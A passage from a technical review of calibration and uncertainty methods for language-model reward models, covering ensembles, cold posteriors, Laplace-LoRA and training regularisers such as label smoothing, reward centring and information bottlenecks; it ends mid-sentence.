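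The advantage disappears when the loss has only one minimum. With a positive $\lambda$, the ten-pair loss is strictly convex, so every member that trains to convergence ends at the same weights wherever it starts. The table compares the methods on that problem at $\lambda = 1$.

| Method | Variance of the weight tested by ten pairs | Variance of the untested weight |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.44 | 1 |
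| Laplace approximation | 0.42 | 1 |
| Variational inference with a Gaussian | 0.43 | 1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout at 10% | 0.26 | 0 |
| Ensemble with the usual L2 penalty | 0 | 0 |
| Ensemble with each member pulled towards its own start | 0.18 | 1 |

In the last row, the penalty pulls each member's weights towards their initial values, drawn at random from the prior, instead of towards zero. Each member keeps its starting value in the untested direction, which restores the full prior variance, but the spread in the tested direction is still too small. *RewardUQ* uses a penalty of this form for its ensembles of small networks. The example is relevant to reward models because training a linear reward head on frozen features is also a convex problem. If an ensemble of such heads is trained with an ordinary weight penalty, any disagreement between them comes only from stopping training early.

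### Whether ensembles are Bayesian

Researchers disagree about whether ensembles are Bayesian, which affects what a developer may conclude from the spread of their predictions. Kristiadi and colleagues listed ensembles among the non-Bayesian methods. A year later, Daxberger and colleagues, a group that includes two of the same researchers, counted them among "strong Bayesian baselines".

Averaging the outputs of several weight settings that all fit the data can be called Bayesian because it has the same form as estimating the predictive integral from a few samples. The settings may come from separate minima, so the estimate can capture parts of the posterior that a single Gaussian leaves out.

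However, the members of an ensemble are not samples from the posterior. Each is the end point of an optimisation, and how often training ends in a given minimum need not match the posterior probability around it. Adding members gives a better estimate of the average over training outcomes, but that average can still differ from the posterior average. In the convex example, a thousand members would still have a variance of 0, while the posterior variance is 0.44. Ensembles also do not provide a marginal likelihood. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) says that they give useful uncertainty estimates but have not solved Bayesian model selection.

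The objections are right about the theory, but they don't show that an ensemble predicts worse than a Laplace approximation, whose Gaussian can also be far from the posterior. The practical difference for a developer is in the untested directions, where the Laplace variance is $1/\lambda$ by construction, so the developer at least knows which assumption produced it. An ensemble's spread depends on the initial weights, the penalty and how long training ran, and a small spread may only mean that the penalty pulled all the members towards the same values.

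## How Bayesian methods and ensembles perform on real networks

Averaging over the posterior gives the best predictions on average if the prior and the likelihood are right, but for a deep network both are guesses. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, 2020) found that the posterior average predicted worse than a single network trained in the ordinary way. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) sampled the posterior using far more computation and found that the average predicted very well on familiar data but badly on corrupted images.

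### A sharpened posterior that predicted better

Wenzel and colleagues used a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and a recurrent network that classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. They drew weights from the posterior by adding noise to gradient descent, so that the weights kept moving among plausible values instead of settling at a minimum. On CIFAR-10, a run of 1,500 epochs gave 27 networks, whose predictions they averaged.

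They then repeated the sampling with a sharpened posterior,

$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \big(p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\big)^{1/T}.$$

Here $T$ is a posterior temperature, which controls how widely the sampled weights spread. It differs from the temperature in temperature scaling, which divides the logits of a trained network. At $T=1$ the formula gives the true posterior. Setting $T=0.1$ is equivalent to counting every training example ten times and multiplying the prior precision by ten. As $T$ goes to zero, the distribution concentrates on the most probable weights.

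In the ten-pair example, under the Laplace approximation, cooling leaves the MAP estimate unchanged and multiplies the variance by $T$. For the new pair in which one answer has three more worked examples, averaging at $\lambda = 1$ lowered the confidence from 0.993 to 0.96, and cooling to $T=0.1$ raises it back to 0.99. Cooling therefore undoes most of the reduction from averaging, so it should make predictions worse if the model is right.

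Lowering the temperature $T$ improved predictions on both tasks. On CIFAR-10, accuracy and NLL improved clearly once $T$ fell below 0.1, and both were still better at $T=0.0001$ than at $T=1$. On the film reviews, the best temperatures were roughly 0.01 to 0.2. Brier score and ECE improved as well. Wenzel and colleagues called this the cold posterior effect and found signs of it in earlier work. Four earlier papers had sampled the posterior at temperatures below 1, one of them because of a coding mistake. Papers on variational inference had often multiplied the KL term by a factor between 1/2 and 1/100,000, which has a similar effect.

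The ordinary network overfitted quickly on the film reviews, so its reported result is the best it achieved on the test set in any epoch. This favours the ordinary network and makes the comparison with it less reliable, but it doesn't affect the comparison between temperatures.

The most obvious of the explanations they tested was poor sampling. To check it, they generated artificial data from the prior of some small networks, which guarantees that $T=1$ is best on average. Their sampler agreed with a more exact one on this data, and both did best at $T=1$. Changing the batch size didn't remove the effect on the real tasks. More samples wouldn't have helped either, because they extrapolated an NLL of 0.341 on CIFAR-10 for an average over infinitely many samples at $T=1$, which is still worse than the averages at lower temperatures.

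The prior looked more suspicious. With random weights drawn from a Gaussian with variance 1, a typical network put most of the training images into the same few classes, whatever the images showed. This is an implausible belief to hold before seeing data. The effect remained at every prior variance tested and grew with the size of the network.

### What very long sampling found

Izmailov and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which computes gradients on the whole training set and rejects some proposed moves to correct for numerical errors. Given enough time, its samples come from the true posterior. They ran it on 512 specialised chips. The CIFAR-10 run produced 720 sets of weights and took as much computation as 60 million epochs of ordinary training. They intended the method as a measurement tool and do not recommend it to developers.

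They also gave the likelihood a clear meaning by using no data augmentation and replacing batch normalisation with a form that treats each image separately. With this design, HMC at $T=1$ beat both a single network and an ensemble of 50 on accuracy and NLL. On the film reviews, $T=1$ gave the best accuracy and NLL of the temperatures they tried, although ECE was slightly better at colder ones.

The table gives their CIFAR-10 accuracies. The corrupted images are the same test photographs with 16 kinds of damage, such as noise, at five intensities.

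| Method | Accuracy, familiar images | Accuracy, corrupted images | Same predicted class as HMC, familiar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 85.5% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% | 88.8% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 77.0% | 91.5% |
| Gradient descent with added noise | 89.3% | 78.8% | 91.5% |
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% | 94.0% (between separate runs) |

On familiar images, the single network was very overconfident, and all the averaging methods were somewhat underconfident. The averaging methods had similar ECE values, so HMC's extra computation improved accuracy and NLL but hardly improved calibration. The ensemble and variational inference were closer to perfect calibration than HMC.

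These accuracies are low for CIFAR-10. Wenzel and colleagues' ordinary baseline, a similar network trained with data augmentation, reached 92.2%, which is higher than HMC achieved without augmentation. A developer who gives up augmentation to get a cleaner posterior can therefore lose more accuracy than averaging over that posterior recovers.

On corrupted images, HMC lost its whole advantage and did no better than a single network, while methods that need less compute kept much of theirs. Among the samplers that need less compute, the one whose predictions were closest to HMC's reached 76.4% accuracy on these images, below the 78.8% of the simplest one. Approximating the posterior more closely therefore does not guarantee better predictions under distribution shift.

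A possible explanation is that the training data don't constrain some of the weights. Suppose a corner pixel is black in every training image. As with the repeated phrases in the ten-pair example, a weight penalty pulls the pixel's weights to zero, while the posterior keeps their full prior spread. When noise brightens the pixel, the output of each sampled network changes in a different, random way. In a linear two-class model these changes cancel out in the average and only the confidence falls, but in a deep network they pass through further nonlinear layers and may not cancel. Cooling the posterior reduces the spread of these weights, and Izmailov and colleagues found that cooling did make HMC considerably more robust to corruption.

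HMC was better at recognising unfamiliar images than at classifying damaged ones. AUROC here measures how well confidence separates CIFAR-10 images from those of another dataset. On photographs of house numbers, HMC scored 0.88, the ensemble 0.85 and a specialised detector 0.99. On CIFAR-100, whose images look much more like the training data, HMC scored 0.857 and the ensemble 0.853. A reward model needs both abilities because it has to notice an unfamiliar answer and also rank it correctly, and a good result on a test of one is little evidence of the other.

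### Is the prior, the augmentation or the labelling to blame?

The HMC results weaken the case against Gaussian priors. Performance changed little over a wide range of prior variances. On the film reviews, a heavier-tailed prior was only slightly better than a Gaussian, with 86.9% accuracy against 86.6% and an ECE of 0.024 against 0.029. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that a wide prior makes nearly every sampled network overconfident, but that these networks disagree, so their average can still be well calibrated.

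Izmailov and colleagues attribute most of the cold posterior effect to data augmentation. The effect disappeared when they ran Wenzel and colleagues' original code without augmentation. Augmentation shows the network many altered versions of each image, while the likelihood still counts the image once. The posterior is then wider than the evidence warrants, and cooling, which sharpens the posterior, partly corrects this.

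Augmentation can't be the whole explanation, because the film-review network showed the effect without it. The two studies disagree about that task, and they used different priors as well as different samplers. Wenzel and colleagues used a prior variance of 1, and Izmailov and colleagues used 1/40.

A third explanation is that benchmark labels are curated. People who assemble benchmark datasets tend to drop images whose class is doubtful, so the remaining labels are more reliable than a single person's opinion. If three people independently gave the same label and the model gives that label probability $p$, the correct likelihood is $p^3$. Using $p$ understates the evidence, and raising the likelihood to the third power corrects this. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reports that curation, augmentation and the prior can each produce the effect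 alone, so finding one cause on one dataset doesn't rule out the others.

*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) reviews evidence that heavy-tailed priors and a better model of label noise each reduce the cold posterior effect, and that accounting for data augmentation doesn't fully remove it for some models. It concludes that nobody has fully explained the effect. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) adds that a wrong prior or likelihood leads to the effect only when the resulting posterior underfits, meaning it fits the data less closely than it should.

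The same work shows that a cold posterior is also the exact posterior of another model with a different likelihood and prior. On this reading, tuning $T$ amounts to choosing a better model and is compatible with Bayesian principles. Wenzel and colleagues had rejected an earlier argument that changing the likelihood alone would be enough, and the newer result changes the prior as well.

The effect has since appeared outside classification. *Priors Matter* (2025) studied Bayesian Q-learning, in which a network learns the value of actions in a game and uses its uncertainty to decide what to try. Over 50 random seeds on a set of simplified Atari games, colder posteriors were clearly associated with better play. This result is harder to explain if the effect is an artefact of image augmentation. The theoretical dispute was therefore still open in 2025, though both sides accept that a lower temperature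 sometimes helps.

A developer can choose the posterior temperature $T$ by NLL on held-out pairs without settling this question. For a Laplace approximation, this only means multiplying the covariance by $T$. The way the data were collected can suggest a starting value. Most preference pairs carry a single rater's label, so the curation argument gives little reason to cool the posterior unless the developer has kept only pairs on which several raters agreed. Duplicates are a reason to raise the temperature instead. If the training data contain each pair in both orders, the Bradley–Terry loss counts the same judgement twice, which makes the posterior too narrow even without cooling.

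### Tuning an ensemble as a whole

Ensembles need much less compute than HMC and were more robust to corrupted data. Developers usually tune the settings on one network, then use those settings to train every member of the ensemble. Fredsgaard and Schmidt tested whether tuning for the ensemble's own performance works better.

The experiments covered four tasks. An ensemble of four residual networks classified CIFAR-10 images, and an ensemble of four small graph networks classified chemical compounds after training on only 3,288 examples. Ensembles of eight networks predicted forest cover from 465,000 rows of map data and sorted 120,000 news articles into four topics. The weight decay for each task was the value with the lowest held-out NLL from a range that always included zero, chosen separately for a single network and for the ensemble.

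Each cell of the table gives the test error, NLL and ECE in that order.

| Task | Single network, own best decay | Ensemble, same decay | Ensemble, decay tuned for it | Ensemble, no decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 4.91%, 0.160, 0.012 | 4.09%, 0.129, 0.009 | 4.12%, 0.127, 0.006 | 6.64%, 0.247, 0.018 |
| Compounds | 20.10%, 0.480, 0.042 | 19.22%, 0.443, 0.034 | 18.47%, 0.435, 0.034 | 18.12%, 0.741, 0.105 |
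| Forest cover | 3.39%, 0.088, 0.003 | 3.31%, 0.084, 0.001 | 3.16%, 0.083, 0.004 | 3.11%, 0.082, 0.004 |
| News | 9.96%, 0.341, 0.045 | 7.55%, 0.232, 0.020 | 7.55%, 0.232, 0.020 | 7.77%, 0.328, 0.029 |

Most of the gain comes from using an ensemble rather than from retuning the weight decay for it. On the images, averaging four networks lowered NLL by 0.031, and retuning lowered it by another 0.002. Retuning also improved accuracy on the compounds and the forest data, and ECE on the images, but it made ECE slightly worse on the forest data. On the news articles, the best decay was the same for one network and for eight. Tuning for the ensemble requires training a whole ensemble for every candidate value, so the paper suggests starting from the single-network optimum and trying a few slightly weaker settings.

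An ensemble could fully replace weight decay on the forest data, which had by far the most training examples. On the images, removing decay made both error and NLL much worse. On the compounds, the ensemble without decay made fewer mistakes than any other version and was right 82% of the time. Yet it was so confident in its mistakes that its NLL was 0.741, worse than the 0.693 it would have got by answering 50% every time on this two-class task. Averaging four overconfident networks had reduced the NLL from 1.072 for a single one, but had not fixed the overconfidence.

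### Why the best penalty differs

The NLL of an ensemble splits into two parts. If $c$ is the strength of the penalty,

$$L_{\text{ens}}(c) = A(c) - D(c),$$

where $A$ is the average NLL of the members and $D$ is the gain from averaging, which grows with disagreement. Tuning on a single network minimises $A$ and ignores $D$.

The slope of $A$ is zero at its minimum, so weakening the penalty slightly from there barely raises $A$. If a weaker penalty also makes the members' predictions differ more, $D$ grows in direct proportion to the change, so the ensemble's NLL falls at first and reaches its minimum at a weaker penalty than $A$ does.

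For the compounds, tuning the decay for the ensemble raised the members' average NLL from 0.480 to 0.485, so the individual networks were slightly worse on average. But the gain from averaging rose from 0.037 to 0.050, so the ensemble's NLL fell from 0.443 to 0.435.

The argument depends on the penalty changing how much the ensemble members disagree. In convex problems such as the ten-pair example, where the members all converge to the same weights, $D$ is always zero, so the same penalty is best for a single member and for the ensemble.

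### Temperature scaling and early stopping for ensembles

A developer can fit a temperature to each member separately or one temperature to the ensemble's averaged prediction. Fredsgaard and Schmidt found the second approach better. On the news articles, with 5% of the training data held out, separate temperatures lowered the members' average ECE from 0.038 to 0.016 but doubled the ensemble's ECE from 0.021 to 0.042. A single temperature left the ensemble's ECE at 0.021. On the images, separate temperatures raised the ensemble's ECE from 0.009 to 0.013, while a single temperature lowered it to 0.005.

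Averaging well-calibrated members tends to give an underconfident ensemble. Suppose two members rely on independent evidence, each gives an answer an 80% chance of being preferred, and both outcomes were equally likely beforehand. Their combined evidence supports a probability of 94%, but their average is still 80%. Slightly overconfident members can therefore produce a well-calibrated average, and calibrating each member first would make that average underconfident.

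A shared temperature isn't always an improvement either. On the compounds, where 5% of the data is only about 160 examples, it raised ECE from 0.028 to 0.039. Fitting it on a very small held-out set can do serious harm. With 100 held-out images, the average NLL rose from 0.13 to 1.05. The likely cause is a run in which the ensemble classified every held-out image correctly. The best-fitting temperature is then zero, which makes every prediction certain, including the wrong ones. Holding out too much data also hurts, because the members have less to learn from. Setting aside 20% of the images instead of 1% raised the ensemble's error from about 4.1% to 4.7%. Holding out 1% to 5% gave the best results.

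Early stopping gave the clearest benefit from treating the ensemble as a whole. Fredsgaard and Schmidt trained networks without weight decay. They stopped either each member when its own held-out NLL stopped improving, or all members when the ensemble's did. Stopping together gave lower error and NLL on all four tasks. The members trained past the point where they would have stopped individually, which generally worsened their own NLL but improved the NLL of their averaged prediction. Stopping together adds little work when the members train in parallel, because they only have to share their predictions on the held-out set. Fitting a temperature afterwards gave no consistent further improvement.

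The members must share a held-out set for this. If each member has a different one, the ensemble as a whole trains on all the data, but no example is unseen by every member. This arrangement performed worst for early stopping. A compromise, in which each member shares half of its held-out data with one neighbour and the other half with another, lets a developer evaluate pairs of members. It helped most where data were scarce. With half of the compounds held out, the ensemble's NLL after fitting a shared temperature was 0.432 with the overlapping sets and 0.478 with a single common set.

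### Cheaper ensembles and fine-tuned language models

Eight full copies of a large language model are usually too expensive, so ensemble members have to share most of their weights. Fredsgaard and Schmidt tested one such design, BatchEnsemble, on CIFAR-10. Its members share one set of weights, and each member multiplies every weight matrix, entry by entry, by its own rank-one matrix.

The members' starting values mattered a great deal. When the entries of the vectors that form these small matrices started at random as +1 or −1, four members reached an NLL of 0.258 and an ECE of 0.020, not far from the 0.221 and 0.014 of a full ensemble. When the entries started close to 1, the members hardly disagreed, and NLL and ECE were 0.440 and 0.058. In this second case, giving each member a separate held-out set was also misleading. One member's training data included another's held-out data, and the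 information leaked through the shared weights, so the held-out results looked much better than the test results.

LoRA adapters are usually initialised to have no effect, so all members of an adapter ensemble begin as the same model and can only diverge during training. Leakage is less of a concern because the shared base model stays frozen. But a short fine-tuning run may leave the members nearly identical, so developers should measure their disagreement on unfamiliar answers before relying on it.

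Laplace-LoRA (Yang et al., ICLR 2024) needs only one adapter. It fine-tunes the language model in the usual way, then fits a Laplace approximation to the adapter's weights. Yang et al. reported considerably better calibration than with ordinary fine-tuning.

The adapter makes the approximation practical. A rank-8 adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has 65,536 weights, 256 times fewer than the matrix. Estimating the curvature takes one more pass over the training data, and each prediction requires a gradient with respect to the adapter as well as the usual forward pass.

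With two possible answers, the square-root formula leaves accuracy unchanged. The method therefore avoids the kind of accuracy loss that HMC suffered on corrupted images, but it also can't improve accuracy as HMC and ensembles can. Its value depends on calibration and refinement, where it has to outperform the same adapter with a fitted temperature. A single temperature may do just as well on familiar questions. The Laplace approximation is more useful when some questions are much less familiar than others, because it can lower confidence on only the unfamiliar ones.

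The next table shows the drawbacks alongside the gains. Each change is relative to a single network in the same experiment, so the rows are not directly comparable.

| Method | Extra cost | Change in calibration | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted temperature (news) | 5% of the training data | NLL 0.322 to 0.289, ECE 0.038 to 0.016 | None |
| Ensemble of 8 (news) | 8 times the training and prediction | NLL 0.341 to 0.232, ECE 0.045 to 0.020 | 90.0% to 92.5% |
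| Ensemble of 4 (images) | 4 times the training and prediction | NLL 0.160 to 0.129, ECE 0.012 to 0.009 | 95.1% to 95.9% |
| Mean-field variational inference (images, no augmentation) | Further training, 50 predictions per image | Lower ECE | 83.4% to 86.5% |
| Gradient descent with added noise (images, no augmentation) | 10,000 epochs, 900 predictions per image | Lower ECE | 83.4% to 89.3% |
| HMC (images, no augmentation) | Over 60 million epochs, 720 predictions per image | Lower ECE, best NLL | 83.4% to 89.6%, no gain on corrupted images |
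| Laplace-LoRA (language models) | One pass over the training data, a gradient per prediction | Considerably better than ordinary fine-tuning | None between two answers |

The two news rows come from nearly the same networks, so comparing them shows the benefit of the ensemble's extra computation. The single network with a fitted temperature had a slightly lower ECE than the ensemble and needed almost no extra computation. The ensemble had a much lower NLL, 0.232 against 0.289, and made about a quarter fewer mistakes. One network with a fitted temperature is enough for a developer who only needs calibrated probabilities on familiar data, but a developer who needs better predictions has a reason to use the ensemble.

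## Regularising a reward model during its training

Most calibration research uses benchmarks in which nearly every label is right. In preference data, a label records one rater's choice between two answers, and another rater might have chosen the other. Researchers have proposed several penalties for training reward models on such data. Some restrict the weights or the rewards, while others change the labels or limit which features of an answer can affect its reward. Nearly all tests of these penalties measure accuracy or the quality of the resulting policy, not calibration.

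### Why a single label invites overconfidence

Suppose 51% of raters would prefer the chosen answer in one pair, and 99% would in another. A calibrated reward model would have a margin of 0.04 on the first pair and 4.6 on the second. But if each pair has only one label, the two labels are the same. At any given margin $m$, both pairs therefore contribute the same loss, $\log(1+e^{-m})$, which pushes their margins up equally hard.

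Only other pairs can keep the first margin small. If the data contain 100 pairs of the same kind, about 49 have the opposite label, and a model that treats all 100 alike minimises its loss with a margin near 0.04. But a large network can tell the pairs apart by a name in the prompt or an unusual word in an answer, so it can fit each label separately. Its loss on these pairs falls from 0.69 towards 0 and its confidence rises towards 100%, although it is still right only about half the time on new pairs of this kind.

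Wrong labels make this worse. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that 20 to 30% of the labels in human preference data are noise. If a quarter of the labels were flipped at random, then even on pairs where everyone prefers the same response, the recorded label would match that preference only 75% of the time. The margin that best predicts the labels on those pairs is $\log 3$, about 1.1, and a model with larger margins would be overconfident on held-out pairs from the same source.

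Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, examined where in the network the margins grow. The reward is the product of the reward head's weight vector and the hidden state, the network's internal representation of the prompt and answer. In four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, the length of the weight vector stayed close to its starting value of 1. The distance between the hidden states of the chosen and rejected answers grew throughout the epoch and became especially large for a minority of pairs. Weight decay on the reward head alone would therefore have little growth to counteract.

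They attribute poor generalisation to the growing spread in the lengths of the hidden states. This part of the explanation is less convincing. In their plots for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the lengths all lie between about 91 and 93, and a 2% difference in length changes a reward by only 2%, so most of the margin must come from the direction of the hidden states.

### Soft and smoothed labels

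The most direct remedy is to put the missing information into the loss. If a share $q$ of the raters chose the first answer, the soft-label loss is

$$-q\log\sigma(m) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-m).$$

The loss is lowest at the calibrated margin, $m = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$, so widening the margin further no longer reduces it. Small panels of raters are still a problem because they can easily be unanimous. If three out of three raters agree, $q$ is 1 and the best margin is again infinite. Laplace's rule of succession would replace 3/3 with 4/5, which gives a margin of 1.4.

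With only one label per pair, a developer can use label smoothing, which sets $q$ to $1-\varepsilon$ for every pair. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the loss on a single pair is lowest at a margin of 2.2, or 90% confidence, so margins stop growing. But the smoothed label is the same for the 51% pair and the 99% pair. Even with many similar pairs to learn from, the loss would be lowest at 50.8% confidence for pairs like the 51% one and 89.2% for pairs like the 99% one, so the model would be underconfident about the clear preference.

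Yang, Ding and colleagues included label smoothing as a baseline and measured the reward models' accuracy on RewardBench. With 40,000 training pairs, smoothing raised the average score of a reward model based on Mistral 7B from 68.2 to 72.1 but lowered the score of one based on Gemma 2B from 64.5 to 61.1. With 400,000 pairs, it raised Gemma's score from 68.2 to 70.6 and left Mistral's unchanged at 76.3. The comparison doesn't measure calibration, which smoothing is mainly meant to improve.

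### Weight decay on a pretrained model

The L2 penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior centred on zero, and *Would I Lie To You?* (2024) argues that zero is the wrong centre for a pretrained model. Pulling pretrained weights towards zero can erase abilities the model has already learned. The paper instead limits how far the weights move from their starting values $\theta_0$, which corresponds to a penalty of

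$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\,\|\theta - \theta_0\|^2,$$

where $\kappa$ is the penalty's strength. In the decoupled version, each optimiser step moves every weight a small fraction of the way back to its starting value.

For a LoRA adapter, ordinary weight decay has nearly the same effect, because shrinking the adapter to zero restores the starting model. It is reasonable to shrink a new reward head toward zero rather than toward its starting values, which are random and contain no knowledge worth keeping.

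There seems to be no published test of how weight decay affects a reward model's calibration. The usual setting can have almost no effect in a short training run, so a decay coefficient in the training configuration does not guarantee that the reward model is regularised.

### Centring the rewards

The Bradley–Terry loss leaves the zero point of the rewards undetermined, and two published penalties fix it. Hong and colleagues add batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, which charges the square of the average reward in a batch $B$ of pairs:

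$$\kappa\left(\frac{1}{2|B|}\sum_{i \in B}\big(r_{c,i} + r_{r,i}\big)\right)^2$$

Here $r_{c,i}$ and $r_{r,i}$ are the rewards of the chosen and rejected answers in pair $i$. Hong and colleagues present the penalty as a way to restrain extreme rewards, but the formula doesn't do this directly. Write each pair's rewards as an average $a_i$ plus or minus half the margin:

$$r_{c,i} = a_i + \tfrac{1}{2}m_i, \qquad r_{r,i} = a_i - \tfrac{1}{2}m_i.$$

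The chosen and rejected scores in a pair sum to $2a_i$, which doesn't depend on the margin between them. If every chosen answer in a batch scores 50 and every rejected one scores −50, the average is zero and there is no penalty, even though the model's confidence on every pair is indistinguishable from 1.

The gradient that the paper prints belongs to a different penalty. It is proportional to each answer's own reward, as it would be for a charge on the squared rewards,

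$$\frac{\kappa}{2|B|}\sum_{i \in B}\big(r_{c,i}^2 + r_{r,i}^2\big).$$

This version does limit the margins. For a single pair with $\kappa = 0.1$, the total loss is lowest at a margin of about 2.1, or 89% confidence. Anyone reproducing the results will need to check which version the released code uses.

Hong and colleagues trained reward models on 51,200 pairs of answers from 17 language models, labelled by a stronger reward model. They tested on familiar and new prompts, with answers from the same 17 models or from four others. They report that, in all these settings, the regularised models agreed better with the stronger model's labels than models trained with the plain loss. They also report that an 8-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on RM-Bench, a harder benchmark, improved by more than 5%. A policy trained against it wrote answers 40% shorter and had a 7% higher win rate on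 AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic comparison of chat answers. If the printed formula is the one they used, these gains must come indirectly, through the hidden states that all rewards share.

They compared the sum-to-zero penalty with two other ways to stop margins from growing. One divides the margin by $\sqrt{r_c^2 + r_r^2}$ inside the loss. Doubling both rewards then leaves the loss unchanged, so the model can't lower it by inflating them. The ratio can't exceed $\sqrt{2}$, which limits the probability inside the loss to about 80%. The other is a hinge loss, which is zero once the margin reaches a fixed value. It doesn't use Bradley–Terry probabilities, so a developer who needs probabilities would have to fit a new function to convert margins into them. The sum-to-zero penalty did better than both in their tests.

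Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BaseReward*, found no benefit from a similar penalty. They trained reward models for text and images on about 200,000 pairs and added

$$\kappa\;\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B}\big(r_{c,i} + r_{r,i}\big)^2.$$

Benchmark accuracy generally fell as they raised $\kappa$ from 0 to 0.1, so they left the penalty out of their final model. They also tried dividing each reward by the logarithm of the answer's length, which didn't help either. The effect of this division depends on the reward scale's arbitrary zero point, since it lowers a long answer's reward if positive but raises it if negative.

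A difference between the two centring penalties might explain the conflicting results. The *BaseReward* penalty pushes the rewards in each pair to sum to zero, while the sum-to-zero penalty does this only for the whole batch. Suppose raters prefer answer A to B and B to C, and both pairs are in the training data. If the rewards in each pair must sum to zero, A and C both need the reward $-r_B$, which contradicts the ranking. The rewards in a batch can sum to zero without this conflict. The experiments also differ in their data and models, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

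### Keeping the language-modelling loss

A reward model starts with a pretrained network and a randomly initialised head. The head's first gradients are nearly arbitrary and can distort representations that would have helped on unfamiliar text. Freezing the network avoids this but leaves it poorly suited to judging preferences. Yang, Ding and colleagues trained Gemma 2B reward models on 400,000 preference pairs and found that accuracy on held-out pairs was only 63.8% with a frozen network, compared with 72.1% after ordinary fine-tuning.

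Their alternative keeps the original text-generation head next to the new reward head and trains both on the same hidden states. The combined loss is

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{text}}, \qquad L_{\text{text}} = -\log\sigma\big(b\,\log\pi(y_c \mid x)\big),$$

where $\pi(y_c \mid x)$ is the probability that the text-generation head gives to the chosen answer, and $\alpha$ and $b$ are constants. The log-probability of a long answer is far below zero, and there the text loss is nearly a straight line. If it is −200 and $b$ is 0.1, the loss is almost exactly 20. In practice the term is therefore close to ordinary language-model training on the chosen answers. It doesn't limit the margins, but the hidden states must remain useful for predicting text.

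Yang, Ding and colleagues motivate the method by imagining a reward model trained against an adversarial policy. Under certain assumptions, this leads to a text-generation loss that links the policy to the reward. They then drop that link and let the text head learn its own weights, so the derivation doesn't guarantee that the final method is robust, and the evidence for the method comes from the experiments.

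The table gives accuracies for Gemma 2B after training on 40,000 pairs. The two benchmarks on the right contain prompts and answers unlike the training data.

| Training method | Held-out pairs | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| Frozen network, new head only | 63.9% | 68.6% | 68.2% |
| Label smoothing | 68.5% | 68.8% | 71.9% |
| Ensemble of three | 69.9% | 72.2% | 71.1% |
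| Text loss on chosen answers | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |

The text loss did better than the ensemble in every column and needs only one model and no extra data. Its advantage was smaller with 400,000 pairs, and the ensemble then scored slightly higher on MT-Bench (73.7% versus 73.4%).

The text loss also helped in best-of-n sampling, where the reward model chose from up to 405 answers per prompt and a separate gold reward model scored its choices. Choosing with a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained with the text loss raised the average gold score by 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary reward model. When Yang, Ding and colleagues flipped 25% of the training labels at random, the gold score still rose by more than 1 without a marked fall afterwards. Random flips are easier to average out than errors that many raters share, so this result doesn't show that the method can handle systematic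 bias.

### Limiting what the reward can depend on

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, restrict how much information about an answer reaches the reward. Their method, InfoRM, inserts a compressed representation $Z$ between the network and the reward. In outline, training maximises

$$I(Z;\,\text{preference}) - \kappa\, I(Z;\,\text{text}),$$

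where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. The first term keeps whatever predicts the rater's choice, and the second discards the rest. This objective, known as an information bottleneck, is too hard to compute exactly, so they optimise a bound on it.

Policies trained against InfoRM beat those trained against a standard reward model when GPT-4 was the judge. Miao and colleagues also report that answers exploiting the reward model are outliers in the compressed representation across four language models and 15 datasets. They say that the bottleneck removes spurious features such as length, but it can remove length only if length doesn't help predict the labels. If raters tend to choose the longer answer, length carries information about their preferences and the first term keeps it.

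A paraphrase penalty instead tells the model directly which differences should not matter. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, built a benchmark by altering RewardBench prompts and answers in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better, such as adding typos or quotation marks. Merely swapping the format of the final answers to maths problems could reduce a reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. To make a model less sensitive to wording, they had a language model paraphrase each training answer $y$ into $\tilde{y}$ and minimised

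$$\big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \kappa\,\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2,$$

where $s$ is a numerical rating in the training data and $\kappa$ is 10. The first term isn't the Bradley–Terry loss, but a developer could add the second to that loss too. It compares two answers to the same prompt, so the arbitrary constant cancels. The best value of $\kappa$ would need new tuning, because Bradley–Terry margins are on a different scale.

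On ordinary chat prompts, the penalty lowered accuracy on the original benchmark from 93.6% to 90.5% but raised it on the altered versions from 78.3% to 82.6%. Adding the paraphrases as extra training examples, without the penalty, gave 80.8% on the altered versions. The penalty also made the model more robust to alterations other than paraphrase. On safety prompts, however, accuracy fell on both the original benchmark, from 84.6% to 78.9%, and the altered versions, from 75.3% to 73.1%. Wu and colleagues suggest this happened because the training data contained no explicit safety examples.

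When the penalised model picked the best of 64 answers or selected answers for fine-tuning, another language model judged the results better than the standard reward model's in up to 59% of cases.

The main results for all these penalties are accuracies, rank correlations or judgements of the policy's answers. They don't include the ECE or NLL of the reward model's preference probabilities, so they don't show whether any of the penalties improves a reward model's calibration.

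### Why shrinking every reward doesn't protect a policy

Lower confidence alone would not make a reward model harder to exploit. A penalty that only divided every reward by the same number $T > 1$ could eliminate ECE if the margins had all been too large by that factor.

Best-of-n sampling would still pick the same answer for every $n$, because dividing by a positive number keeps the rewards in the same order.

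For reinforcement learning with KL strength $\beta$, take the factor $1/T$ out of the whole objective:

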